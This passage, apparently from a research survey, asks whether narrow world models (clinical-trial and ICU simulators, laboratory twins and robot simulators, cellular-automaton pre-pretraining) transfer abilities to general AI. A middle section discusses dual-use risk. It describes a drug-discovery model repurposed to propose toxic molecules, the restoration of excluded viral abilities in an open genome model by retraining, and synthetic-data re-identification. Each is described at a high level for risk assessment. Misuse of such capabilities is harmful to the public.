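| Registry-trained trees | 30% | 21% | −0.12 (−0.21 to −0.05) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 57% | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.31) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 35% | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.17) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36% | 40% | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.15) |

The registry-trained model predicted better without information about which drug the trial had tested. Other ways of encoding the drug brought its skill closer to zero but never clearly above it, so Koyun concludes that the model had no detectable interventional skill. Random variation in trial results can't explain the failure, since it would still have allowed a skill of up to 0.87.

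Claude Sonnet 5's predictions did depend on which drug was tested. When Koyun swapped the two groups, its prediction changed sign in 86% of cases, compared with 7% for the registry-trained model. Replacing the drug with an unrelated one, such as an allergy medicine in a heart trial, made its predictions worse than hiding the drug. Its skill of 0.20 probably understates its knowledge, because the rest of the protocol often reveals which drug was tested. With the drug hidden, Haiku guessed the right drug class from the protocol 45% of the time, compared with 2% by chance.

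Memorisation is a possible explanation, as language models may have been trained on the results of older trials. Koyun could check this only for Llama, using 217 comparisons from trials that finished after its training data ended. Llama's skill on these comparisons was 0.01, but the interval from −0.10 to 0.12 is too wide to show whether memorisation is the explanation.

Koyun thinks the language models' skill most plausibly comes from pretraining text about pharmacology and drug classes. If so, general pretraining supplied the ability that matters most for choosing a treatment, which thousands of narrow training examples did not. The result doesn't directly apply to Comet, EHRWorld or TWIN-GPT, which Koyun didn't test and which learn from patients' histories instead of trial summaries. A network trained on detailed records might learn more about drugs than the decision trees did.

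### Why ignoring treatments limits planning and spillover

If a model doesn't account for treatment, it predicts the same future for every option, so a planner can't use it to choose between them. A model that includes treatments can be even worse if it was trained on ordinary care, because doctors give stronger drugs to sicker patients and the model may wrongly predict that those drugs lead to worse outcomes.

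Suppose 100 severely ill patients receive a drug and 40 die, when 50 would have died without it. Another 100 patients, who are only mildly ill, don't receive the drug, and 10 die. A model trained on this data without a record of how ill the patients were would predict that 40% of people die with the drug and 10% without it. An agent using the model to prevent deaths would withhold the drug from everyone, and 50 of the severely ill patients would die instead of 40.

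Randomised trials avoid this problem, but a simulator trained on them still has to represent the treatment's effect. For TWIN-GPT, Wang and colleagues simulated patients as if they had received the other treatment and compared them with the most similar real patients who had received it. A separate model predicted severe outcomes with an AUROC of 0.821 for the simulated patients and 0.838 for real data. The simulated patients were therefore realistic, but Wang and colleagues didn't hide the treatment to check whether it affected the simulations. Waxler and colleagues leave questions such as "what if this patient started metformin today?" to future work.

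The same weakness makes these simulators poor training environments for general agents. If an agent's choices have no effect, it can't learn much about planning, and if they have the wrong effect, it learns to exploit the simulator's mistakes. Fixing the weakness would make the simulators more useful to doctors and better for training agents, so low spillover through this route is partly a sign that they don't yet work well enough.

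If a model predicts the effects of interventions poorly, its knowledge of cause and effect is less valuable to others, but that doesn't rule out transfer through its weights. Language models learn a great deal that is useful elsewhere just by predicting text, and a network that predicts medical events could also learn reusable ways to track long sequences.

### A virtual intensive-care unit

Some useful decisions don't require a model of what a drug does. In *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a model to help hospitals plan beds and staff. They trained a transformer only on records from one Boston hospital, which covered 364,627 patients and 94,444 intensive-care stays between 2008 and 2022.

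The model tracks 64 measurements, such as heart rate, and 25 types of event, such as the start of breathing support. It can predict a patient's condition at any future time. To simulate a longer stay, it draws one possible outcome, adds it to the history and predicts again. Li and colleagues then froze the model and connected it to a simulated unit in which patients compete for beds, nurses and doctors.

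The model's AUROC was 0.937 for death in hospital but only 0.682 for readmission within 30 days. Li and colleagues also generated 16 possible futures for each of 670 patients. Over 14 days, the average simulated stay was 2.92 days, close to the real average of 2.80, but 44% of simulated patients started breathing support, compared with 30% of real ones.

Much simpler Markov models predicted how many patients would be in each condition about as well as the neural model did. Markov models track only a few states, such as whether a patient needs support for one organ or two. The neural model's advantage was that it also used patients' earlier conditions. Li and colleagues matched 404 pairs of patients who had just begun a period of support for one organ. One patient in each pair had previously needed no support, and the other had needed it for two organs. Those who had previously needed no support,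 and so were getting worse, were 6.7 percentage points less likely to come off support within 24 hours. The neural model predicted a difference of 6.4 points, while the Markov models predicted none because they couldn't distinguish the two groups.

The simulated unit also gave a realistic result on a staffing question. With few staff, doing urgent tasks first reduced the total wait for urgent care by 15.8 hours per simulated patient, and by 15.0 hours when Li and colleagues replayed the courses of real patients through the same unit. But they assumed the arrival rates, task times and staffing levels, because the hospital's records didn't include its queues.

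Li and colleagues say their model learned associations under past care, not the causal effects of treatment. It can estimate how a new rule would change waiting times, but not how many patients would die because they waited. A hospital could use it to plan a rota, but shouldn't use it to decide whose treatment can safely be delayed.

### How far the abilities travel

The clearest evidence is for transfer between countries. Fan and colleagues describe Delphi-2M, a model trained on data from 400,000 people in the UK that predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases. Its developers validated it on data from 1.9 million people in Denmark without changing any parameters.

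There is less evidence of transfer between hospitals. Comet's data came from 310 health systems, but Waxler and colleagues split it by patient, so the test patients came from the same systems as the training patients. EHRWorld and the intensive-care model were both trained and mainly tested on data from the same Boston hospital. Li and colleagues write that using their model in other hospitals would require external validation.

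*TwinWeaver* (Makarov, Bordukova and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer from ordinary care to clinical trials. It fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a general language model, on records from a group of 93,054 patients with 20 types of cancer. On two trials it had not seen, the model's zero-shot forecasts of blood tests were about as accurate as those of models trained on similar trials, and fine-tuning improved them. However, both trials studied lung cancer, which was already in the training data.

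Transfer between diseases looks harder. Makarov and colleagues also tested a medical model trained on data from 2.5 million patients. It predicted cancer outcomes less well than their own model. They suggest this may be because its fixed vocabulary covered only 11 of the 283 cancer therapies in their data. A language model can process the name of a new drug, even if it has learned little about the drug. Koyun tested the registry-trained model by holding out one area of medicine at a time. The model gave ranges that should have contained 90% of results, but they contained between 77% and 95%, depending on the area.

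No one appears to have published a test of whether training on patient records improves a model at non-medical tasks. DT-GPT's ability to chat isn't evidence of such an improvement, because BioMistral, the model it was built from, could already chat. A basic test would be easy for Mu and colleagues, who have three Qwen models with and without medical training and could run both versions of each on standard tests of reasoning and programming. Testing Comet would take more work, because it would first need new layers for text and some training on text.

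The recent method that most deserves such a test is an extension of Makarov and colleagues' cancer model. They used reinforcement learning to train the model to write out its reasoning before forecasting a blood count, with higher rewards for smaller errors. Medical records could supply millions of forecasting problems that a computer can score. Training on them might improve a general model's reasoning about uncertain events, or it might teach the model only the usual course of a blood count after chemotherapy.

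Patient models can also do harm without any spillover. With TWIN-GPT, an attacker who already had some patients' records could recognise about 20% of them in the synthetic data and so learn that those people had taken part in the trial. Koyun's main worry is that a company could cite a simulator's overall accuracy to justify a smaller trial or a missing control group, even if the simulator contains no information about the drug.

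## Laboratory simulators and misuse within a domain

A laboratory bench is easier to model than a patient because an engineer can describe much of what happens on it in terms of volumes, positions and times. Developers use laboratory simulators to check experiments before using any reagents, and to let AI agents practise.

### A ledger for the bench

*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, Google's system for a robot that moves liquids between small containers. VERID keeps a digital twin of the bench, a model that stays synchronised with the real equipment. The twin is a tree of objects in which a plate contains wells, a well contains a liquid, and a lid may cover the plate. VERID records each object's location and condition, and each liquid's identity, volume and height. It also tracks the number of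 pipette tips left and the elapsed time.

An agent writes its experiment as a series of short programs. Before the robot runs each program, VERID runs it on a copy of the twin. Suppose a well can hold 300 microlitres and already contains 150, and a program adds 100 microlitres twice. The total would reach 350, so VERID rejects the program before any liquid moves. In one test, an agent tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough. The tips spanned 72.0 millimetres and the trough was 71.2 millimetres long, so VERID rejected the move and the agent used seven tips instead.

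This is a hand-written world model with a small range of dynamics. It tracks volumes but doesn't predict how well liquids mix. In another test, an agent diluted food dyes in steps that should each have halved the concentration, but most reduced it by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.8. A person who watched the video found that dense dye was collecting at the bottom of the wells and that some tips were pressing against the floor. The agent then changed the tip height and mixing, and the average factor rose to between 1.92 and 1.99.

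VERID's twin has no trained weights to reuse, and its ledger of wells and pipette tips has little value outside a laboratory. The method could be used more widely. For example, a warehouse operator could test each program on a copy of the warehouse's current state before a robot runs it, but software engineers could easily think of this without VERID.

### Chemistry with changeable laws

*ChemWorld* (Qiu, Li and Wang, 2026) simulates what happens to liquids, whereas VERID tracks where they go. Researchers build a "world" by combining components for processes such as reactions, heating, distillation and crystallisation. A compiler rejects combinations that couldn't work, for example because two components use different units.

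The agent sees its task, the permitted operations, the instruments and its remaining supplies, but not the laws that determine the results. When it submits an action, ChemWorld checks whether the action is possible, calculates the outcome, and then either accepts it or restores the previous state. A failed attempt can still use up time or materials, as it would on a real bench.

Researchers can change one hidden law without changing anything the agent sees. One such law determines how a product divides between water and an organic solvent. Suppose the product is 4 times as concentrated in the solvent, so that with equal volumes 80% of it ends up there. Qiu and colleagues' altered law raises the concentration ratio to the power of 1.75, which brings it to about 11.3 and the share in the solvent to about 92%. An agent could discover the change only by taking measurements.

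All 52 new worlds that Qiu and colleagues generated ran to completion, and every run could be replayed exactly. One AI agent also completed a 15-action experiment, using all four of its permitted measurements. These results show that the software works, but Qiu and colleagues did not train any agents in it or claim that skills learned there would carry over to a physical laboratory.

ChemWorld is narrow, but it might still teach an agent general skills. An agent can memorise what usually works in a simulator with fixed laws, but if the laws keep changing, it has to decide what to measure, notice unexpected results and revise its plan, as scientists in every field do. *ChemDeduce* (2026) sets a similar problem, in which an agent requests simulated experiments to identify an unknown chemical. Nobody appears to have tested whether practice in either environment improves an agent's work in other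 sciences.

### From bookkeeping to robot skills

VERID can leave most of the physics to a liquid-handling machine that makes a limited set of movements. A robot arm that has to open tubes and carry plates around a room needs a much richer model. *BioAgent-World* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds one from observations of a real laboratory. The model still keeps a ledger of details such as whether a tube is capped and how much liquid it contains. But it also represents the shapes of objects, their friction and how their parts move, because a simulated rack can look right and still be impossible to put a tube into.

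Zhang and colleagues generated demonstrations in this simulator and used them to train three kinds of robot policy. They trained matching policies on equal amounts of data from real robots, then tested all six on 11 laboratory skills, with 20 real-world attempts at each skill.

| Policy | Starting point | Success after real data | Success after simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Pretrained robot model | 82% | 75% |
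| LingBot-VA | Pretrained video and action model | 78% | 71% |
| Diffusion Policy | Random weights | 50% | 44% |

The simulated data was therefore almost as good as real data, and took much less time and labor to produce. Producing 2,200 usable demonstrations in simulation took about 7.5 hours and 3 hours of human work, compared with 37 hours and 74 hours of human work on real robots. The two policies that began with general pretraining did far better than the one that began with random weights. Their architectures also differ, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, but it does suggest that general robotics training helps with laboratory tasks. Zhang and colleagues report no test of the reverse, such as whether learning to handle tubes makes a robot better at kitchen work.

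*LABWORLD* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by reconstructing a laboratory from ordinary video. It uses a general vision-language model to identify the objects and events in a recording, and other general tools to estimate depth and build three-dimensional models of the equipment. People can edit and replay the resulting scene. LabWorld also uses knowledge of the procedure to correct the reconstructed movements. Without this correction, the reconstructed pipette overlapped slightly better with its image in the video, but its movement satisfied only 5 of 35 physical checks, compared with all 35 with the correction. So in many of the failures, the pipette looked right from the camera's position but missed the beaker or passed through something. Huang and colleagues did not train an agent in these scenes.

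The events that LabWorld recognises include grasping, placing, inserting, opening and closing, all of which also happen in a kitchen. Other tools for laboratory robots also overlap with robotics outside the laboratory. In *LabVLA*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026) present a simulation engine that can assemble laboratory scenes for 16 types of robot, and they call its architecture "domain general". They start their robot policy from a general vision-language model and train it on household and tabletop demonstrations before laboratory data.

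There is no exact point at which such a domain stops being narrow, but the change in what the model represents is a useful sign. Entries such as "well C3 contains 150 microlitres" mean little outside a laboratory. Camera images, contact forces and arm movements are used throughout robotics, so a model that predicts or generates them can share data, weights and methods with robots elsewhere. By that standard, VERID is narrow and BioAgent-World is a general robotics method applied to laboratories. Funders who support projects like BioAgent-World because laboratories are a bounded domain may be paying for progress in robotic manipulation, which could be worth having but is a form of spillover.

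### What agents learned in simulated laboratories

Delley and colleagues tested whether one agent's experience could help the next. In each challenge, an automated system prepared four mixtures of two dyes, and an agent had to work out their composition using one plate, a limited supply of pipette tips and a camera. The score measured the error in the agent's predictions, with zero being perfect. The first agent's error rose from 247 to 307 over four rounds of experiments. That agent then wrote down what it had learned about the camera and pipetting small volumes. A second agent read these notes before a new challenge and finished with an error of 58.

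That is a large improvement, but the evidence is thin. The two agents faced different challenges, and another agent had reached 85 in an earlier challenge without notes. When agents had to plan the whole experiment in advance, the one with notes had a slightly higher error than its predecessor (162 compared with 142). The agents also learned from physical experiments, while VERID's simulator checked their programs. The lessons were stored as text about one set of equipment, so they would be of little use to an agent elsewhere.

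In SciDisco, which the ChemWorld paper cites as an example of training agents in scientific environments, agents write Python code to analyse existing datasets rather than work in a laboratory. In *Scaling Scientific Discovery Environments for Turn-Level Agentic RL*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave each task a hidden map of the steps needed to test a hypothesis, such as inspecting the data, fitting a model and checking the result. If a task has four such steps and a final submission, the agent earns one-fifth of the reward for completing each.

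Xu and colleagues trained the language model Qwen3-14B, raising its score on DiscoveryBench, a test of forming hypotheses from scientific data, from 20.0 to 35.2. On DataSciBench, which covers data science more generally, its success rate rose from 32.4% to 56.2%. More than half of that gain came from imitating worked examples, before any reinforcement learning. On DABStep, a set of 450 business-analysis tasks, its score rose only from 12.4% to 17.8%.

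The business result is a small gain outside the intended domain, and with 450 tasks it is probably not due to chance. But business analysis also involves tables and code, so this is transfer to a neighbouring field. Other coding work might have helped just as much, but Xu and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on an equal amount of it.

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test outside the laboratory. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each in one of four text environments, then tested each copy in the other three. In one environment, ScienceWorld, the agent types commands to carry out simple experiments with simulated tools and materials. The table compares the copy trained there with one trained on household chores.

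| Test environment | Success before | After laboratory training | After household training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory (ScienceWorld) | 18.0% | 38.2% | 10.0% |
| Household chores | 21.9% | 19.8% | 82.5% |
| Online shopping | 38.3% | 35.8% | 30.5% |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 14.1% | 12.0% | 9.8% |

Reinforcement learning in ScienceWorld, a laboratory simulator, doubled success there and slightly reduced it everywhere else. This is evidence against general spillover, at least for a small model trained briefly. It isn't conclusive, because all the copies of the model had first imitated examples from the laboratory, household and shopping environments. Those examples helped them keep their household and shopping skills, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training in ScienceWorld.

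Training in ScienceWorld harmed other skills the least of the four environments. Liu and colleagues think this is because its descriptions contain a lot of information and its tasks require long plans. In the other three environments, adding irrelevant details to what the agent read during training improved its overall performance on unfamiliar tasks by 6% to 43%. If this pattern holds, making laboratory simulators more detailed could also make them better for training general agents. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that four environments are too few to establish the pattern.

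### A drug-discovery model turned towards toxicity

A model can be dangerous in its own domain even if it doesn't advance general AI capability. For example, a saboteur could misuse an accurate grid model. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known demonstration of this risk in chemistry.

One research team included employees of a small American company whose software proposed new molecules as possible medicines and predicted their toxicity so that chemists could avoid harmful ones. For a conference on chemical and biological weapons, the team examined what would happen if someone used the same predictions to look for toxic molecules. In less than six hours, the software proposed about 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons. The team didn't make any of them. Many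 of the predictions may have been wrong, and turning a list of molecules into a weapon would take much more work. Still, the researchers had worked in drug discovery for years without seriously considering this use of their software.

Publishing that software would have added very little to general AI, because it couldn't hold a conversation, write a program or control a robot. It was dangerous because it was accurate on one narrow subject, toxicity. The company couldn't simply remove that ability, because chemists also use toxicity predictions to make medicines safer.

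ChemWorld may have the opposite combination of risks. Its laws are simplified and researchers can change them, so it is a poor guide to which real substances are dangerous, but an agent might learn general habits of experimentation in it. Comparing the two systems only by how narrow they are would miss this difference. Narrowing a domain can reduce general spillover while concentrating a model's ability in an area where harm is possible, so developers need to assess spillover and misuse separately. They can measure spillover with tests on unrelated tasks, but assessing misuse requires domain experts to consider the worst thing someone with full access could do with the model.

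### Leaving dangerous data out

More recent assessments have applied this kind of expert judgement to biological models. In their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe rated 57 of the most advanced tools, such as systems that design proteins or predict the properties of viruses. They put 13 in the highest category of concern, eight of which were fully open. These ratings combine expert opinions about what the tools could contribute to misuse, and aren't evidence that anyone has caused harm with them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites another survey, in which only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards.

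Some developers have responded by leaving hazardous data out of training. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute and its partners, learned from genomes across all domains of life, but its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants). In *Genome Modeling and Design Across All Domains of Life with Evo 2* (2025), Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report that the model performed poorly on those viruses as a result.

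Here, making a model narrower reduced the potential for misuse, but the effect of narrowing depends on what developers remove. Evo 2 lost only a small, dangerous part of its breadth, whereas a specialised toxicity model keeps little except the dangerous part. Exclusion also has a drawback, because a model that works well on these viruses could help people who develop vaccines and antiviral drugs.

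Leaving data out of training protects less when anyone can download the weights. *Open-weight Genome Language Model Safeguards* (Black, Hanke et al., 2025) found that further training could partly restore the missing abilities, though on one prediction task the retrained model's AUROC was 0.6, only slightly better than chance. Leaving data out should therefore stop casual misuse of Evo 2, but may only slow down a skilled team that has suitable data and computing power. Restricting access to the most sensitive datasets would make this retraining harder.

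### The physical barriers that remain

The main reply to these worries is that a design on a computer harms nobody by itself. An attacker would still have to obtain the materials, make the substance and handle it without being caught or injured. There is good evidence that this is difficult. Delley and colleagues note that in leading protein-design projects, which had expert staff and good equipment, between 60% and more than 80% of the designs that looked best on a computer failed in laboratory tests. An attacker's designs would presumably fail often too, and testing them would be dangerous and conspicuous.

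The Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and years to work on biological weapons, yet its biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. Its chemical attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed more than a dozen people. Practical obstacles stopped the group's biological programme but only limited its chemical one, so they are no reason to ignore chemical models.

Robots don't yet remove the need for manual skill in the lab. *SciHorizon-ELAB* (Qin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) turned written protocols into 300 simulated robot tasks and tested three policies on ten of them. The best policy averaged a 49.7% success rate. In BioAgent-World's physical tests, the policies trained on simulated data put the lid back on a plate in only 15% to 45% of attempts.

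Liquid-handling machines, which avoid most of these movements, are further ahead. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents ProtoPilot, which turns a scientist's goal into a protocol and then into code for laboratory machines. Its code passed automatic checks in 96.6% of 294 tasks. Code that passes should run on the machine, but the experiment can still fail. In one of the real experiments, early attempts failed, and ProtoPilot revised the protocol until the result was correct. People supplied the materials and equipment, but the system did part of the troubleshooting that would otherwise require an experienced biologist.

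Practical skill is therefore likely to become a weaker barrier as laboratory automation improves, so preventing misuse will depend more on controls on materials and access. Laboratory simulators could help with these controls. VERID already rejects programs that would damage equipment or combine incompatible chemicals, but a protocol can pass both checks and still have a harmful purpose. Delley and colleagues propose extending these checks to recognise protocols for making DNA or RNA and send them for biosecurity screening. They want this screening to consider what a sequence does as well as whether it resembles a known pathogen. A laboratory that ran such a check on every job could stop a dangerous order even if the customer had designed it with a model that had no safeguards.

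## Cellular automata: an artificial world that improves language models

ChemWorld lets researchers change a hidden law while everything the agent sees stays the same. Lee and colleagues used a new law for every sequence, in a world with no real subject matter. They trained language models to predict patterns of cells on a grid and found that the models then learned ordinary text faster. If training on such a small world can improve a language model, a narrow subject does not rule out spillover through weights.

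### A world of cells

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states. At every step, each cell takes a new state that depends on its own state and its neighbours' states, and all the cells follow the same rule. The simplest kind is a row of zeros and ones. Under one rule, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, so a row with a single 1 develops like this:

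0001000 → 0010100 → 0100010

A cell and its two neighbours can hold eight combinations of 0s and 1s, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each combination, which gives 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Some rules make the row stop changing almost at once, while others produce very complicated patterns.

In a neural cellular automaton, the rule is a small neural network. Lee and colleagues used a 12-by-12 grid whose edges join up, with ten possible states per cell. The network reads a cell and its eight neighbours and chooses the cell's next state, with a tiny amount of randomness. For each sequence, they used a new starting grid and a new network with random, untrained weights.

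Many random rules are too simple to be useful, so Lee and colleagues compressed each sequence with gzip, a common file-compression program, and kept it only if the compressed version was more than half the original size. They then cut each grid into 36 blocks of four cells and gave each of the 10,000 possible blocks its own token. A language model reads the blocks in order, grid by grid, and predicts the next block.

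A sequence has at most 2,048 tokens, or about 53 grids. Nine cells with ten states can form a billion patterns, but 53 grids contain only about 7,500 cell updates. Most of a rule therefore never appears in the sequence, and the model has to infer the rule's general form from examples.

### Automata first, language second

Researchers call this extra stage pre-pretraining because it comes before the usual pretraining on text. Lee and colleagues trained a network on 164 million automaton tokens, replaced its input and output layers, and trained the whole network on web text, mathematics or code. They trained their largest model, which had 3 billion parameters, on 98 billion tokens of educational web pages, so the automata made up less than 0.2% of its training data.

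One baseline had no first stage. Others were trained in the first stage on balanced brackets, general web text (the C4 dataset) or educational web text, with the same budget as the automata. The table shows the final perplexity of models with 1.6 billion parameters. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token. A value of 14 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens.

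| Main training data | No first stage | Automata first | Brackets first | Web text (C4) first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 14.66 | 13.82 | 14.36 | 14.69 |
| Mathematics | 8.11 | 7.70 | 7.91 | 8.14 |
| Code | 1.92 | 1.84 | 1.85 | 1.89 |

Training on automata before text lowered perplexity by 4% to 6%. On educational web pages, the advantage grew with model size. The 1.6-billion-parameter model reached the baseline's final perplexity 1.3 times faster, and the 3-billion-parameter model 1.6 times faster.

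In a deliberately unequal comparison, Lee and colleagues gave another model 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text in the first stage, almost ten times as much data, and let it keep its input and output layers. The most surprising result is that the automaton-trained model still finished with 5% lower perplexity and learned 1.4 times faster. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model first learns shallow, local patterns from text, and that text is repetitive, whereas each automaton sequence has a new rule to work out.

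The gains on reasoning tests were less consistent. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of problems solved in at least one of 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9% (p = 0.007). On BigBench-Lite, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, the score with four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5% (p = 0.003), but with one attempt it fell slightly, from 15.4% to 15.0%. HumanEval scores did not improve significantly over the baseline. Each figure is an average over four training runs. The models are small, and Lee and colleagues leave open whether the gains would persist in leading models, which train on trillions of tokens.

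### What the network kept

In the resetting test described earlier, the attention layers mattered most. Resetting the other layers improved the result when the main training data was web text, presumably because those layers had stored statistics specific to automata, but made almost no difference when it was code. Lee and colleagues conclude that attention learns general ways to track dependencies, while the other layers store more domain-specific patterns.

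Lee and colleagues also looked for induction heads, parts of attention layers that help a model continue a repeated pattern. When "Marie" reappears in a text that earlier mentioned "Marie Curie", an induction head attends to "Curie", the word that followed "Marie" before. The researchers gave the networks random sequences that repeated once, and counted the heads that attended to the right place more strongly than 99% of heads in untrained networks. The automaton-trained networks had 22 times as many of these heads as the untrained networks.

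This mechanism is plausible because predicting an automaton also involves finding an earlier matching case and predicting the same outcome. But language models also develop induction heads from ordinary text, so training on automata may only make the heads form sooner.

### Why code and prose benefit from different rules

The best automata for web text were the least predictable ones, which gzip compressed to more than 50% of their original size. The best ones for code compressed to 30–40%. The training data showed a similar difference, with code compressing to about 32% and web text and mathematics to 60–70%.

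Lee and colleagues therefore suggest matching the complexity of the automata to that of the target text. Code repeats names and follows strict forms, so practice at tracking regular structure may be enough. Prose is less regular, and a model may benefit more from practice at finding weak patterns over long distances. This explanation is reasonable, but the comparison covers too few kinds of text to establish it.

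More variety did not always help. As the number of automaton tokens grew, automata with ten or fifteen states stopped producing gains, while two-state automata continued to help. Lee and colleagues think the smaller set of rules may have more consistent dynamics. Another possible reason is that nine two-state cells can form only 512 patterns, so one sequence can show the model nearly the whole rule.

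### A replication that removes much of the gain

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, repeated one of these experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and about 9 billion tokens of web text. Training on automata before the web text improved perplexity by 5.4%, much as Lee and colleagues had found. But when they made the random starting values in the input layer much smaller, the model trained only on web text improved by 9.0%, and the two methods performed equally well. They didn't search again for the best number of automaton tokens after this change, so automata training might have kept a small advantage with better tuning.

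In further experiments with well-chosen starting values, training first on automata or brackets still helped when the model had only 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit had disappeared by 1 billion tokens. When this first stage shared a fixed computing budget with the text, it never improved the model's predictions of text. Even with only 100 million tokens of text available, training on them again was a better use of the computation.

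Stern and colleagues also found a possible reason why automata had beaten ordinary text. An optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, keeps a running record of recent changes. Earlier researchers, including Lee and colleagues, cleared this record between the two stages even when both stages used text. Stern and colleagues found that clearing it made the text-trained model worse, so the earlier comparison may have put ordinary text at a disadvantage.

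The evidence on benchmarks is more favourable to artificial data. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) tested models with up to 7 billion parameters. At 3 billion parameters, training on automata before text raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 1.2 points, and training on brackets raised it by 1.3. The gain from brackets persisted after 100 billion tokens of text, but averaged 0.6 points at 7 billion parameters. Most of these results come from single training runs, and Yamaguchi and colleagues didn't vary the starting values, so the replication's main criticism may apply here too.

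A company with plenty of text and well-tuned training should therefore expect much less than a 1.6-fold speed-up, and perhaps no improvement in how well its model predicts text. The spillover matters more to a team with very little text. The same would probably be true of a narrow world model that transferred in this way, since training on plenty of text is a very strong alternative to starting from its weights.

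### The case for variety

The automaton data has only one grid size, ten states and no connection to any real subject, but if no sequence appears twice, its 164 million tokens contain at least 80,000 different rules. Each new sequence then has a new rule, so memorising earlier rules doesn't help the model predict it. The model has to infer the rule from the grids it has just seen. Language models do something similar when they pick up an author's style or a new term from earlier in a text.

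Experiments with much simpler tasks support this account. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), small transformers read pairs of numbers produced by a hidden formula and had to predict the next result. Models trained on up to about 64 formulas behaved as if no others existed and failed on new ones. Models trained on many more learned to work out a new formula from the examples.

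In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) found that networks change suddenly from memorising to generalising as the number of tasks grows. They attribute this change to how fast different parts of the network learn, not to a lack of room for memorising. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) showed that how widely the training tasks are spread also matters. A model may therefore learn less from a thousand nearly identical rules than from a hundred very different ones.

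Models for tabular data provide evidence from a more practical field. *Shaping the Prior* (2026) trained such models on artificial tables and removed one property of the data at a time. The diversity of the mechanisms that generated the tables contributed most to performance on other data.

A model of one fixed system doesn't have to infer the system's structure from its input. If a power grid's layout never changes, the model can store the layout in its weights during training and then needs only the grid's current state to make a prediction. Even varied training cases may not help if they all follow the same law. Vafa and colleagues' orbit model, for example, still learned shortcuts.

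### Fixed rules can transfer too

The bracket experiments show that variety of rules isn't strictly necessary. *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) used an artificial language in which every opening bracket must eventually close, though pairs may cross, as in "( [ ) ]". This rule is the same in every sequence. A 1-billion-parameter model that first trained on the brackets needed 33% fewer tokens in total (1.10 billion) to match a model that trained on 1.63 billion tokens of text.

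Hu and colleagues tested whether the bracket rule itself mattered. Training on random strings made the model worse at language. Training on imitation data with the same short-range statistics but without the rule helped less than training on the real brackets. Hu and colleagues also identified the half of the attention heads that mattered most for brackets. After training on text, a model that kept only those heads predicted language better than one that kept a random half.

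Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, came closest to testing a single fixed world. They trained each model on just one of the 256 simple automaton rules described above, then froze it and trained only new input and output layers for visual puzzles and chess. Models trained on rules with complex behaviour generally learned the puzzles faster and predicted chess moves better than those trained on simple rules, although some very chaotic rules also gave poor results. The current row completely determines the next one, yet models trained on complex rules also attended to earlier rows, so a fixed rule can teach a model to use context it doesn't need. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare training on one rule with training on many.

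Yamaguchi and colleagues think that practice at retrieving information from far back transfers to language, which could explain the results for both kinds of data. A model has to find an earlier open bracket to predict a closing one, and the corresponding cell in the previous grid to predict an automaton. To support this explanation, they tested a task that requires removing repeated symbols from a list, which depends only on whether a symbol has appeared, not where. Starting training with this task lowered the average benchmark score by 7.2 points.

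But retrieval can't be the whole explanation. Hu and colleagues also tried a language in which the second half of each string copies the first. A model must retrieve symbols from exact positions to predict these strings, yet training on them didn't help it predict text at all. The benefit may come from having to work out which earlier information is relevant, which both crossing brackets and changing rules require.

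### Real domains and related tasks

Data from a real scientific domain transferred much less. In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) trained small models on one type of data, then on English, Dutch and Chinese. Piano music, artificial grammars and one set of automata helped the most, and the best of these cut the tokens needed to match the baseline by about 40%. Protein sequences helped only about as much as random numbers. Extra English text did better than all of them, and none of the non-language data reliably improved scores on language tests.

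The protein result is the most relevant to narrow world models, because proteins have a lot of structure that matters to biologists. Either that structure wasn't useful for language or the small model couldn't learn it. A larger protein model might transfer more.

How closely the source tasks relate to the target also matters. Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, trained small transformers on between one and sixteen tasks about whole numbers. They then used twenty examples to teach each model to subtract one from a number. A model trained on eight tasks, including adding one, reached 72% accuracy. Without the adding-one task, accuracy fell to 17%. A model trained on all sixteen tasks reached 21%, partly because it had practised each task less.

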